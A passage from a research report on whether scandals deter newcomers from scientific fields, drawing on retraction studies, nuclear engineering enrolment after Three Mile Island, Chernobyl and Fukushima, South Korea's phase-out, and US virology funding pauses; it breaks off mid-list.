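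In the original study, first and middle authors were less likely than last authors to publish in the field again after their paper was retracted. In biomedicine, the first author is often the student or postdoc who did the experiments, and the last author usually runs the laboratory. Fields also lost more citations when the first author was to blame. These results count against one explanation the researchers wanted to check, that fields shrank because disgraced laboratory heads stopped training newcomers. But everyone in this comparison had signed a retracted paper, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an innocent student would react.

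### Do scientists avoid the topic or its reputation?

A fall in new papers may be sensible. In the early 2000s, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs was found to have faked results on transistors made from organic materials. Later research suggested that the effect he reported was impossible in those materials, so scientists who left the topic had learned something true. Azoulay and colleagues contrast this learning effect with Hwang's case, where an association effect would explain why researchers avoided ideas that later proved useful.

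Their first test of the two explanations uses only the 589 retractions with invalid findings. If related articles suffer only because readers learn that a result is false, the loss should be similar whether the author lied or made a mistake. Related articles lost 7.8% after deliberate deception but had no measurable loss after an honest mistake. This looks like stigma, but the estimate for honest mistakes is imprecise and compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a 10% rise.

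Readers may also infer more from fraud than from a mistake. They might reasonably conclude that fraud is common in the field, or that progress there had become so difficult that people had to cheat. Azoulay and colleagues doubt this, because the damage was greatest in fast-growing fields, which don't look exhausted. Their argument seems weaker against the idea that fraud is common, because a fast-growing field has many recent results that nobody has had time to check.

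The second test compares citations by company scientists with citations by academics. Company scientists mostly want a product that works, and should care less than academics about what other academics think. If scientists avoid a field because its findings are unreliable, both groups should cite it less, but if they mainly fear for their reputation, citations by academics should fall more.

Academic and company citations of the retracted papers both fell by about 73%. For related articles, academic citations fell by 5.3% and company citations by only 0.6%. The researchers report that this difference is statistically significant, although the company estimate alone is consistent with a fall of up to 5%.

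The gap between academic and company citations might arise because companies cite more applied research, which may be easier to replace with other work from the same field. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues separated articles that a patent had cited from the rest. Among articles that no patent had cited, which made up more than 90% of the related articles, academic citations fell by 6.9% and company citations by 0.5%, so the gap remained. Among articles that a patent had cited, academics hardly reacted either.

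Companies might also react less because they already check published findings before spending money on them. They would then learn less from a retraction than academics do, and the gap between the two groups' reactions would partly reflect learning. Citations are also an imperfect measure of avoidance. Azoulay and colleagues point out that authors sometimes omit a citation to make their own paper seem more original, and may get away with it more easily when the omitted paper is close to a retracted one. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with researchers fearing for their reputations, but they cannot rule out learning. An association effect probably explains part of the loss, but nobody can yet say how much.

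Some caution about neighbouring papers is justified. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed about 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 0.035% of those that cited no retracted paper and 0.27% of those that cited one. Part of this gap arises because retractions cluster in certain journals, but among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited a retracted paper still had three times the odds of being retracted. Even so, more than 99% of the papers that cited a retracted one were not retracted themselves. Citing a retracted paper was also uncommon among the related articles that Azoulay and colleagues studied. Only about 8% of those published late enough to cite the retracted paper did so.

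Sexual misconduct allegations allow a purer test of reputational effects because they don't cast doubt on the science. In *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research*, Widmann, Rose and Chugunova (2023) studied 212 scientists at US universities who faced allegations that became public and led to some action. Citations to the accused scientists' earlier papers fell by about 5% a year compared with other papers in the same journal issues. Former co-authors cited the accused 29% less and co-authors of those co-authors 8% less, while more distant researchers did not measurably react. Papers that included a former co-author cited the accused 39% less if the first author was a man and 20% less if the first author was a woman. Widmann and colleagues attribute about half of the men's reaction to a wish to distance themselves from the accused.

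The study also lists other possible motives, such as punishing the accused or suspecting that someone who abused people might also have falsified data. The close colleagues were probably also more likely to have heard about the case. The study concerns individuals, so its percentages don't carry over to fields, but it suggests that people react most when they have a visible personal tie to the scandal. A student outside the field has no such tie but would acquire one by joining.

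### What happens to people linked to a retraction

Students considering a field may also look at what happened to the people already in it. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, followed 376 US medical school faculty members who had a paper retracted. To separate damage to the person from damage to the field, they looked only at the faculty members' earlier papers on other subjects. Citations to these papers fell by 10% compared with those of similar authors. Eminent scientists lost almost 20% of these citations when the retraction was for misconduct, but no more than others when it was for an honest mistake.

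Their model explains this as colleagues learning about the author's reliability. If p is the probability they give to a scientist being reliable, and unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones, a retraction lowers p to p / (p + α(1 − p)). If α is 4, a scientist with a p of 0.9 drops to 0.69, and one with 0.5 drops to 0.2. If α is 20, the same two scientists drop to 0.31 and 0.05. Weak evidence lowers p less for the more trusted scientist (by 0.21 against 0.30), while strong evidence lowers it more (by 0.59 against 0.45). A retraction for misconduct counts as stronger evidence than one for a mistake.

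Colleagues may still have been wrong to treat misconduct as more informative than honest mistakes, because misconduct was no more concentrated among scientists of low reputation than mistakes were. The researchers suggest that colleagues judged badly or mostly heard about the famous cases.

Within a team, a retraction hurts junior members more. In work that Uzzi (2018) presented, eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier papers after a retraction, while less eminent co-authors lost a substantial share, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. This is consistent with the previous result, which compares the leaders of different teams, because a famous professor can lose more than an obscure one and still lose less than their own student.

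Colleagues who had nothing to do with the misconduct are also affected. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens studied cases that the US Office of Research Integrity investigated between 1993 and 2008. Scientists who had worked with the guilty person in the past, but not on the fraudulent research, received 8–9% fewer citations afterwards than past collaborators of equally eminent honest scientists. They had chosen their colleague before anyone knew of the misconduct, so the choice revealed little about their honesty. Hussinger and Pellens told Retraction Watch (*Work with someone who later commits misconduct?*, 2017) that the link was causal if one accepts the assumptions of their statistical models.

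A smaller study in *PLOS One* found no significant loss of citations even for scholars accused of scientific misconduct. It covered 15 scholars accused of scientific misconduct and 15 accused of sexual misconduct, and citations fell significantly only for those accused of sexual misconduct, according to Times Higher Education's *Fewer citations after sex misconduct claims, not research fraud* (2025). With groups this small, a loss of 10% would be hard to detect.

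Hussinger and Pellens point out that penalising innocent colleagues gives them a reason to keep quiet about fraud. Yet Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found in *The Retraction Penalty* that authors who reported an error themselves lost no citations to their earlier papers, while the average loss across all retractions was 6.9% a year. Young scientists exposed Hwang's fraud, and according to *What's next for Korea's stem-cell research?* in The Christian Science Monitor, the investigators' report praised them as "our hope for the future". A field that visibly protects people who report errors or fraud might lose fewer newcomers, though none of these studies tested that.

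Some researchers stop publishing after one of their papers is retracted. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) examined 14,579 researchers whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. This overstates the effect, because many students publish one paper and then take another kind of job. If the journal retracts that paper within a year, the student is counted as having left around the time of the retraction.

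One study matched 2,743 scientists who had a retraction with similar scientists who had none, and found that those with a retraction left publishing earlier. The gap was wider when the retraction had attracted more attention online and in the news. Scientists who stayed after a retraction kept more collaborators and gained more new ones than their matches did, but these collaborators were generally less senior and less productive. Those in the first three years of their publishing careers were much more likely to leave than others. *Costly Collaborations* (2014), which followed co-authors of retracted biomedical papers, likewise found worse consequences for first authors than for last authors.

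Retractions can also leave newcomers without a position, even if they had no part in the misconduct. In 2014 the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, had two papers retracted because of misconduct. Hussinger and Pellens report that its budget fell by 40% and half of its laboratories closed, merged or moved. A student who had hoped to join one of those laboratories might have found no position, even if the scandal bothered neither them nor anyone else.

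### Measuring newcomers directly

None of these studies counts the students or young scientists who join a field for the first time. The estimates for fields come from a period when retractions were rare. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* that the number of retractions per paper doubles about every five years. At that pace, retractions would be about ten times as common now as in 2009. A single retraction may therefore be less of a shock today, although a cluster could do more damage. Failed replications, such as those in psychology, differ from retractions because they are common in some fields and scientists often dispute what they mean.

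Researchers can ask young scientists about their plans instead of waiting for them to publish. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) did this in *Before the Exodus?*, a survey of young scientists in the United States that was not about retractions. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. Some of the others will stay anyway, but researchers could use a similar survey to ask doctoral students, in fields with a recent retraction and in comparable fields without one, whether they were avoiding the topic, a particular supervisor or research altogether.

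## Student numbers in nuclear engineering after reactor accidents

Nuclear engineering has a yearly count of newcomers, which the retraction studies lack. The US government has funded the count since the early 1970s. Its organisers send a questionnaire to whichever department teaches the subject, because other surveys missed students at universities that award the degree through mechanical or electrical engineering. The record now covers the accidents at Three Mile Island in March 1979, Chernobyl in April 1986 and Fukushima in March 2011.

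| Year of graduation | Bachelor's degrees | Master's degrees | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 824 | 487 | 110 |
| 1981 | 642 | 315 | 131 |
| 1984 | 728 | 316 | 132 |
| 2000 | 159 | 133 | 74 |
| 2001 | 120 | 145 | 80 |
| 2010 | 443 | 303 | 113 |
| 2013 | 655 | 362 | 147 |
| 2014 | 627 | 322 | 169 |

Accidents alone can't explain the changes in the number of bachelor's degrees awarded in nuclear engineering. The number peaked in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. It reached its lowest point in 2001, fifteen years after Chernobyl, and was still rising in 2013, two years after Fukushima.

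### Three Mile Island and the earlier decline

The autumn enrolment figures in Oak Ridge Associated Universities' *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees, 1981* show that the decline started before Three Mile Island. The National Research Council committee of 1990, however, thought that the accident had turned students away.

| Autumn | Third-year undergraduates | Master's students | Doctoral students |
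|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 869 | 1,414 | 665 |
| 1976 | 944 | 1,329 | 583 |
| 1977 | 1,022 | 1,168 | 577 |
| 1978 | 898 | 1,064 | 585 |
| 1979 | 807 | 958 | 630 |
| 1980 | 743 | 866 | 619 |
| 1981 | 724 | 876 | 577 |

Master's enrolment peaked in autumn 1975 and had fallen by a quarter by autumn 1978, the last count before the Three Mile Island accident. The number of third-year undergraduates fell by 12% in the year before the accident, 10% in the year after it and 8% in the year after that. If the accident had been the main cause, the decline should have sped up in autumn 1979, but it slowed slightly. The accident may still have prolonged a decline that would otherwise have ended.

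Engineering as a whole is a good comparison group because it is so large that students leaving nuclear engineering hardly affect its total. Between 1977 and 1981, bachelor's degrees in all engineering subjects rose by 57%, while those in nuclear engineering fell by 19%. Nuclear engineering's share of engineering degrees dropped from 1.98% to 1.02%. About half of that drop had happened by June 1979, too soon for the Three Mile Island accident in March to have caused it.

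The steepest fall was in master's degrees. It was about a third in 1979–80 according to the National Academies chapter, but the annual figures show a fall of 21% in 1980, from 463 to 365, and 32% over two years. Lower enrolment accounts for a little more than half of the two-year fall. Universities awarded 44 master's degrees in 1979 for every 100 master's students enrolled the previous autumn, and 36 in 1981, so more students must have left early or taken longer to finish.

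Worry about the field's future could explain this, but so could good job offers. In 1980 employers offered new engineers with a bachelor's degree an average of about $21,000 a year, while an assistant professor in an engineering school earned $19,000 for nine or ten months' work. The number of new graduates with a bachelor's degree in nuclear engineering who went into industry rose by 41% between 1979 and 1981.

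The collapse in reactor orders fits the timing of the decline better than the accident does. American utilities ordered far fewer reactors after 1974 and were cancelling earlier orders well before Three Mile Island. Students could see from this that the industry would be smaller than they had expected, and master's numbers began to fall soon afterwards. Undergraduate numbers peaked later, perhaps because many of the record class of 1978 had started university in 1974, before the change was obvious.

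There were still jobs after the cancellations. Utilities were finishing plants they had ordered earlier, and the foreword to the 1981 survey describes increasing demand for trained staff. But a student choosing a forty-year career might reasonably care more about future reactors than about that year's vacancies. The enrolment figures can't separate the effect of students learning about long-term job prospects from the effect of fear or stigma after the accident.

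Students who started university soon after the Three Mile Island accident still chose nuclear engineering. According to Oak Ridge Associated Universities' *Nuclear engineering enrollment and degrees, 1984*, the number of bachelor's degrees in the field rose from 674 in 1983 to 728 in 1984, which was 13% more than in 1981. Most of the 1984 graduates would have started in autumn 1980, more than a year after the accident. The number of master's degrees did not recover, and undergraduate enrolment was falling again by 1984.

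Doctoral enrolment rose by 8% in the autumn after the accident, and the number of doctorates held steady. One reason may be that doctoral students depend on research grants, and much of the grant money had little to do with power stations. In 1988–89, fusion and plasma physics received 44% of the research funding in nuclear engineering departments, while civilian nuclear power received 15%. However, two universities held most of the fusion money, so fusion funding can't explain steady numbers everywhere.

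### Chernobyl and the collapse of the 1990s

Chernobyl's effect is harder to judge, because the decline was already under way. The committee expected about 400 bachelor's degrees in both 1988 and 1989, down from 728 in 1984. But the class of 1988 was finishing its second year when the accident happened, and many of its members had probably already chosen their major. The "Chernobyl Class" that departments talked about was probably the class of 1990, which started university a few months after the accident. (The chapter's online text says 1980, which must be a scanning error.) Some departments told the committee that interest among new students had since risen by as much as 50% in two years, so the accident may not have deterred students for long.

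Enrolment fell much more in the 1990s, when there was no comparable reactor accident. At the end of the 1980s, US programmes had about 1,200 students in the last two years of the bachelor's degree. In 2000 they had 463, according to the *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Brief* (2001) from the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE), which now runs the survey. The programmes awarded 74 doctorates in 2000, the fewest since the survey began.

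*Undergraduate Enrollment Drop Threatens Nuclear Science*, in The Scientist, reported that the committee had forecast a shortage of nuclear engineers by the mid-1990s. But utilities hired a smaller share of the shrinking classes, from 19% of bachelor's graduates in 1984 (nearly 140 people) to 10% in 2000 (16 people). If they had been short of engineers, that share should have risen. The true figure for 2000 is probably somewhat higher, because universities did not know where about a quarter of that class had gone. Even so, weak demand seems a better explanation for the small class of 2000 than Chernobyl, which happened fourteen years earlier on another continent.

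### Who was left, and the cohort gap

While the number of doctoral students held steady, the share who were foreign nationals rose from 33% in autumn 1976 to 50% in autumn 1978. The number of American doctoral students fell from about 390 to about 300 in those two years and then changed little up to 1981, so this shift also came before Three Mile Island. Foreign nationals remained between 45% and 50% of doctoral students throughout the 1980s.

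Foreign nationals earned 47% of US nuclear engineering doctorates in 1981, partly because engineering in general had many foreign doctoral students; they earned 37% of all US engineering doctorates that year. Americans could also leave for well-paid industrial jobs more easily than students on temporary visas. This is selection by outside pay, which doesn't require stigma. The foreign share fell when Americans returned to the subject in the 2000s, and by 2014 it was 33% of doctorates, according to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2014 Data* (2015).

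The teaching staff changed as well. When the committee surveyed departments, 67% of nuclear engineering faculty were full professors, 21% associate professors and only 12% assistant professors, the usual rank for a first permanent-track post. Almost a quarter of the faculty were over 60.

Younger staff also had somewhat different interests. Among those who studied fuels, materials or waste, the younger ones leaned towards waste management and the older ones towards fuels and materials. Only 15% of the staff who studied reactor operations were under 40. Nuclear waste needs managing even if nobody builds another reactor, so waste management was a sensible specialism for anyone who expected the industry to shrink. Some of the difference may be only in how researchers described their work, since the committee noted that they adopt fashionable terms to reassure sponsors.

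The cohort gap first became a problem in the universities. The committee calculated that departments would need to hire about 15% of new doctoral graduates for ten years just to replace retiring professors. In 1981 only 8% of new graduates, or ten people, took academic jobs in the United States. The share rose to 14% in 1984 but was back at 8%, or six people, in 2000. Foreign nationals could fill some of the gap, but 23 of the 62 who earned doctorates in 1981 took jobs with foreign employers.

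Many universities closed their programmes, and a closed programme cannot admit students when interest returns. The survey went to 73 institutions in 1981 and 38 in 2000, and it found 32 programmes in 2011.

Small graduating classes leave a gap in the industry's workforce that moves slowly up through the age groups. Assuming they graduated at 22, the 824 people who earned bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering in 1978 reached 65 in 2021. The 120 who graduated in 2001 are now about 47, the age at which an engineer might take over from the retiring generation. Employers can make up some of the difference with mechanical and electrical engineers, who need extra training but do many of the same jobs.

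Published workforce figures are too coarse to show how well this has worked. According to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*, 17% of US nuclear workers are over 55, 60% are between 30 and 54, and 23% are under 30, while 29% of other energy workers are under 30. The small classes of the late 1990s and early 2000s fall entirely within the 30-to-54 group, along with the much larger classes that followed.

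### The United States after Fukushima

American nuclear engineering had been growing for a decade by the time of the Fukushima accident, with bachelor's degrees rising from 120 in 2001 to 443 in 2010. The students who began this recovery were too young to remember Three Mile Island. IEEE Spectrum's *Core Studies Make Comeback* notes that they were in elementary school when Chernobyl exploded and describes an improving job market.

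The number of bachelor's degrees rose by another 18% in 2011, according to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees, 2011* (2012). Those graduates had chosen their subject years earlier and were almost finished when the Fukushima accident happened, so the rise does not show that it had no effect. Enrolment that autumn is slightly better evidence. The number of undergraduates in their last two years rose by 30%, so the accident did not drive many existing students out. Graduate enrolment fell by 4%, its first fall in ten years.

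Upper-year enrolment in the United States first fell in autumn 2013, when students who had started university in autumn 2011 reached their third year. It fell by 9%, to about 1,990 (ORISE, *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2013 Data*, 2014). In autumn 2014 it fell by a further 28%, to about 1,440, with declines in three out of four departments. Most of the new third-year students that autumn had applied to university after the accident. This timing fits a delayed Fukushima effect, so the rise in 2011 does not show that American students were unaffected.

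The job market may also have turned students away. Fewer 2010 graduates planned to work for nuclear utilities than in earlier years, according to ORISE (2011), and the number going to other nuclear-related employers had fallen every year since 2008. Both trends started before Fukushima. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) attributed slow job growth for nuclear engineers to the recession and cheap natural gas. Nobody seems to have asked the students who chose other subjects whether they were responding to the accident, the job market or both.

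Graduate student numbers again moved differently, rising by 6% in autumn 2014 while undergraduate numbers fell sharply. ORISE (2024) reports that US universities awarded 208 doctorates in nuclear engineering in 2022, the most since 1966, but that the total number of nuclear engineering degrees in 2021 and 2022 was the lowest in more than a decade. Bachelor's degrees had fallen to 454, a quarter below their 2012 level. The 2022 total may be slightly too low, because only 31 of the 35 programmes supplied data on degrees.

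The record for doctorates is partly a delayed result of the earlier boom. A student who finished a doctorate in 2022 had probably earned a bachelor's degree around 2016, when classes were still fairly large. Doctoral graduates also have a different job market. Of those who graduated in 2013, 33 went to work for the federal government or the Department of Energy's contractors, and only five went to nuclear utilities. Doctoral students who expect to work in a government laboratory have less reason to care whether utilities are closing reactors.

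### Japan's slow decline

In Japan, where the accident happened, the number of students entering nuclear-related courses has fallen much further, but most of the decline came either before the accident or after 2015. The intake peaked at 673 in the early 1990s and was 317 just before Fukushima, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As Fukushima memories fade, Japan embraces a nuclear-powered future*. The Japan Times reported an intake of 298 in 2015, only slightly lower, but by 2024 it had fallen to 177.

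The student intake peaked about five years after Chernobyl and had fallen by more than half before the Fukushima accident. It fell by 6% in the first five years after Fukushima and by another 41% in the next nine. If stigma were the main cause and faded as people forgot, most of the fall after the accident should have come early. These figures may miss an early dip, since the education ministry recorded a sharp fall in new undergraduates in April 2012.

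Several slower changes could explain the later fall. Japan has fewer 18-year-olds each year, and many universities have renamed or reorganised their nuclear departments, according to a government report described by Univ Journal. The number of nuclear specialists on university staffs was also still falling. In a JAIF report, Professor Kitada of Osaka University said he expected to lose more teachers in future reorganisations and that job opportunities had declined since the accident.

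People in the industry do describe stigma. Keiji Matsunaga, who joined Toshiba's nuclear business from university in 1991, told The Standard in *As Fukushima memories fade Japan embraces a nuclear powered future* that he had always been conscious of it. Some years after Fukushima, his teenage daughter argued with a teacher who said that nuclear power was dangerous. Yet Matsunaga joined at about the time when nuclear engineering student numbers in Japan were highest. A stigmatised field can still fill its student places if the jobs look good enough.

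Kenta Kakitani, the Tokyo graduate student, told The Japan Times that the industry was unpopular because people thought it was in decline and because having to dismantle the wrecked reactors gave it a negative image. The first reason is a learning effect, and the second sounds more like an association effect. The later recruitment fairs attracted more employers but few students, which gives some support to the second.

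### South Korea's phase-out without an accident

South Korea's government turned against nuclear power without an accident at home. Moon Jae-in promised during the 2017 presidential campaign to phase out nuclear energy, mainly because of public concern about air pollution and nuclear safety, according to Carnegie Endowment (2017). After taking office, he said the government would scrap all plans for new reactors. The country had 24 reactors, which generated about a third of its electricity.

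The existing workforce reacted quickly. Lee and Lee report in *Transition Team Officially Declares 'Nuclear Phase-Out Cancellation'* that resignations from nuclear posts at Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-run operator, rose from 50 in 2017 to 165 in 2018. Doosan, the main reactor manufacturer, lost about a third of its nuclear staff in five years. The industry's sales in 2020 were 19% lower than in 2016.

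Lee and Lee also report that 595 students dropped out of nuclear departments at 13 universities between 2017 and 2021. This figure is hard to interpret, because students drop out of every subject and Lee and Lee don't say how many left before 2017. The employment rate for nuclear graduates fell from 42.1% in 2016 to 36.9% in 2020, but the pandemic had begun by then, so the policy may not have caused all of the fall.

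Kim and Moon, in *Nuclear Engineering Students Decrease by 6.3 per 100,000*, compared the number of graduate students in nuclear departments in 2018 and 2019. The number fell from 54 to 33 at Chosun University and from 56 to 41 at Kyung Hee University, but only from 224 to 213 at KAIST, a leading science university.

These differences seem to follow job prospects. Asia Economy reported that the share of Kyung Hee's nuclear graduate students who found jobs fell from 100% to 61%, while KAIST's share rose by one percentage point. It attributed the general decline mainly to private companies hiring fewer people. The subject's damaged reputation alone would not obviously explain why KAIST was affected so little. However, this comparison covers only two universities, and KAIST's prestige may protect its students from stigma.

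Professors told Kim and Moon that the policy was discouraging excellent students. They may be right, but none of these figures measures ability, and nuclear professors had an interest in blaming the policy. A third-year student at Seoul National University said that many classmates had entered the subject to contribute to the country and worried more about harm to the country than about jobs. A president who says the country doesn't need their work might especially discourage students with that motive. But the students interviewed had decided to stay, so their accounts may not reflect the views of those who were discouraged.

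A later government abandoned the phase-out in 2022, and the workforce recovered faster than student numbers. The number of workers fell from 37,261 in 2017 to 35,104 in 2021, then returned to about 37,000 by 2024, according to Daum News' *Korea struggles to find new workers for growing nuclear reactor industry*. By then the industry needed 40,000 workers. Only three students joined KAIST's nuclear and quantum engineering department in the first quarter of 2024. The number of nuclear-related university departments fell from 15 in 2009 to eight in 2023, although some may have closed before the phase-out.

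An experienced engineer can return within months if a company starts hiring, but a new student must believe the jobs will still exist in ten or twenty years. A government energy agency quoted in the same article said that steady recruitment depends on trust that every future administration will support the industry. In January 2026 the government of Lee Jae-myung, from the same party as Moon, confirmed that it would build two new reactors (The Financial News (2026)). Support from both main parties may reassure students more than the 2022 policy change did.

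### New demand from data centres

Demand for nuclear engineers is a popular subject again, partly because of artificial intelligence. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are investing in small reactors to power data centres, according to *LSU's Nuclear Engineering Program Prepares Students for the Big Energy Era* (Griggs, 2025), and the United States plans to triple its nuclear capacity by 2050. The University of Tokyo also mentions data centres when explaining to prospective students why interest in nuclear power has returned.

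Some universities are adding places for nuclear engineering students. Kansas State University has reinstated its nuclear engineering major, according to the Kansas public radio station KMUW (2026). Louisiana State University may turn its minor in nuclear power engineering into a major if it finds enough interest among staff, students and employers (White, 2026, *LSU eyes nuclear power engineering major as industry demand builds*). The Department of Energy has awarded $49 million to ten university-led projects for safety training and workforce development (Penn State, *$2M DOE grant to fund development of nuclear industry readiness program*).

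There are signs that students are responding. UW–Madison's *Undergraduate Student Enrollment* reports record numbers in autumn 2025 and the department's largest incoming class, with 50 new students in nuclear engineering and 20 in engineering physics. But this is one department, and the newest national survey covers enrolment only up to autumn 2022, so nobody can yet say whether the national decline in bachelor's degrees has ended.

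Forecasts of demand also differ. According to Penn State, the workforce for US reactors should grow from about 100,000 to 375,000 by 2050. KMUW reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for nuclear engineers to decline slightly. The two forecasts cover different periods and occupations, since a reactor also needs welders, operators and technicians, but a student would judge the job prospects very differently depending on which one they read. The U.S. Department of Energy, using a narrower definition, counted 67,900 nuclear energy workers in 2024, almost the same as in 2023, although employers expected to hire more.

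Pay doesn't yet suggest a severe shortage of engineers. The median nuclear engineer in the United States earns about $128,000 a year, which is less, after adjusting for inflation, than the 2012 median of $104,270.

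## Funding limits and political pressure in virology

Students can respond to a reactor accident by choosing a subject other than nuclear engineering, but damage to virology's reputation has mostly affected newcomers through the agencies that fund research and the officials who write its safety rules. Many doctoral students depend on a professor's grant. If the agency pauses that grant, a current student may lose their project and a prospective one may find no place, even if neither cares what the public thinks of virologists.

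Most of the argument is about gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Virologists use the term for many harmless experiments, but the disputed ones could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* cites an estimate by Michael Imperiale, a virologist who has advised the US government, that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do these disputed experiments. Banning only these would close few places to newcomers, so any large effect on entry would have to involve people who would study viruses in other ways.

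### From bird flu experiments to a funding pause

In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Some colleagues feared terrorists could use the two resulting papers as instructions. A government advisory board that included Imperiale first recommended removing some details, then voted in early 2012 to publish both papers in full. Bird flu researchers voluntarily paused their work until January 2013 to allow time for debate, and the US government issued new rules the following month, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

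The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that each such study carried a small chance of starting a pandemic, and that the benefits were doubtful because findings about one flu strain may not hold for another. In one case, virologists found that a mutation crippled a common strain, but the same mutation began to help that strain as it evolved in nature. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, one of the scientists behind the bird flu experiments, replied that the work had already been useful because it showed that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines.

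Several safety lapses in the summer of 2014 drew attention to Lipsitch's side. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with anthrax, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured NIH storeroom, and news broke that the CDC had sent out a dangerous flu virus by mistake. None of these lapses involved gain-of-function research. Hundreds of scientists signed a statement calling for an assessment of the experiments' risks and benefits, and hundreds signed another expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

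That October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause also held up influenza projects that turned out to be low-risk. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois told Undark that he had waited several months for a grant to study a strain he considered low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he had not proposed to create a new virus. He suspects that the grant reviewers misunderstood the project.

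Seema Lakdawala was a postdoc at the NIH that summer and spent about a month helping to check hundreds of thousands of stored flu samples. When she opened her own lab at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015, she cut back her work with dangerous pathogens. Two years later, the university's biosafety officers brought police to confiscate a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses, which they thought were subject to special rules. The FBI called her, and she hired a lawyer. Lakdawala says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous, while the university maintains that it followed the correct procedures.

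Lakdawala's is one of the few detailed accounts of a virologist changing topic at a stage of entry, in her case the start of her first faculty post. She stayed in virology and now works at Emory University, so a count of virologists would not show her change of topic.

### Funders after COVID-19

The government lifted the pause in 2017 and began sending the riskiest proposals to a health department committee whose members were anonymous. One scientist, who also asked for anonymity, told Undark about applying to the NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. The team used a weakened virus and thought the proposal did not need special review, but the NIH disagreed. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The process took 29 months, about half the length of a five-year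 doctorate.

By then the pandemic had turned a debate among specialists into a partisan one. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, near the market linked to many of the first known cases, had used NIH money for coronavirus research. Some scientists suspect that the pandemic began with an accident there. Others, including the virologist Felicia Goodrum, think the evidence favours spread from animals.

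If the virus did escape from a laboratory, a student who avoided the most dangerous coronavirus experiments would be responding to real evidence about their risk, which would be a learning effect. But the escape would be little evidence about the safety of most other virology. If the student avoided that work too because the public had come to distrust all virologists, that would be an association effect.

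Politicians in both parties put pressure on funders. Republicans in Congress and several states introduced bills to restrict gain-of-function research, and Florida's became law in 2023. In 2024 the Biden administration suspended the grants of EcoHealth Alliance, the nonprofit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute, after both Democrats and Republicans criticised it for failing to meet reporting requirements. Funders also withdrew from research that had no connection to EcoHealth.

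The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research* describes a proposal by Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University to infect ferrets with a mutant bird flu virus. The proposal passed the government's strictest biosafety review, but the NIH turned it down. According to Sutton, health officials mentioned the controversy over the lab leak theory when they advised him to pursue different experiments. US development officials also ended a $125 million programme to collect animal viruses abroad after two senior Republican senators demanded it.

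Sutton's case is the clearest example of stigma acting through a funder. Reviewers had already judged the experiment acceptable under the rules, so safety alone probably doesn't explain the refusal. A student who wanted to join the project would have lost the opportunity because officials worried about the field's reputation, even if the student didn't share that worry. But this is Sutton's account, and funding agencies reject many good proposals for ordinary reasons.

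### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to replace the existing policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than fourteen months. The Congressional Research Service (2025) said it was unclear whether the old rules still applied in the meantime.

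| Date | Research covered | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new funding while the government assessed the risks |
| 2017 | The riskiest experiments on possible pandemic pathogens | Possible after review by a health department committee |
| May 2024 | A wider range of experiments | Possible after outside review, from 2025 |
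| May 2025 | Anything that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research | Suspended until a new policy was ready |
| July 2026 | Research on any biological agent that could lead to one of seven outcomes | Banned if dangerous; uncertain cases go to an independent body |

Two days after the order, the NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would no longer accept applications for such research. In June it told grant holders that it would terminate dangerous projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the others, according to the University of Maine. NIH staff listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not dangerous. But Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a pause. The NIH called the staff's selection inappropriate in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential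 dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, describes the 40 projects that the NIH paused in 2025. About half were on tuberculosis, which scientists don't usually expect to cause a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly. A newcomer could not have avoided the pause simply by staying away from experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

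The new rules, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), are dated 20 July, and the government released them on 28 July. They define research as dangerous if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
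- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
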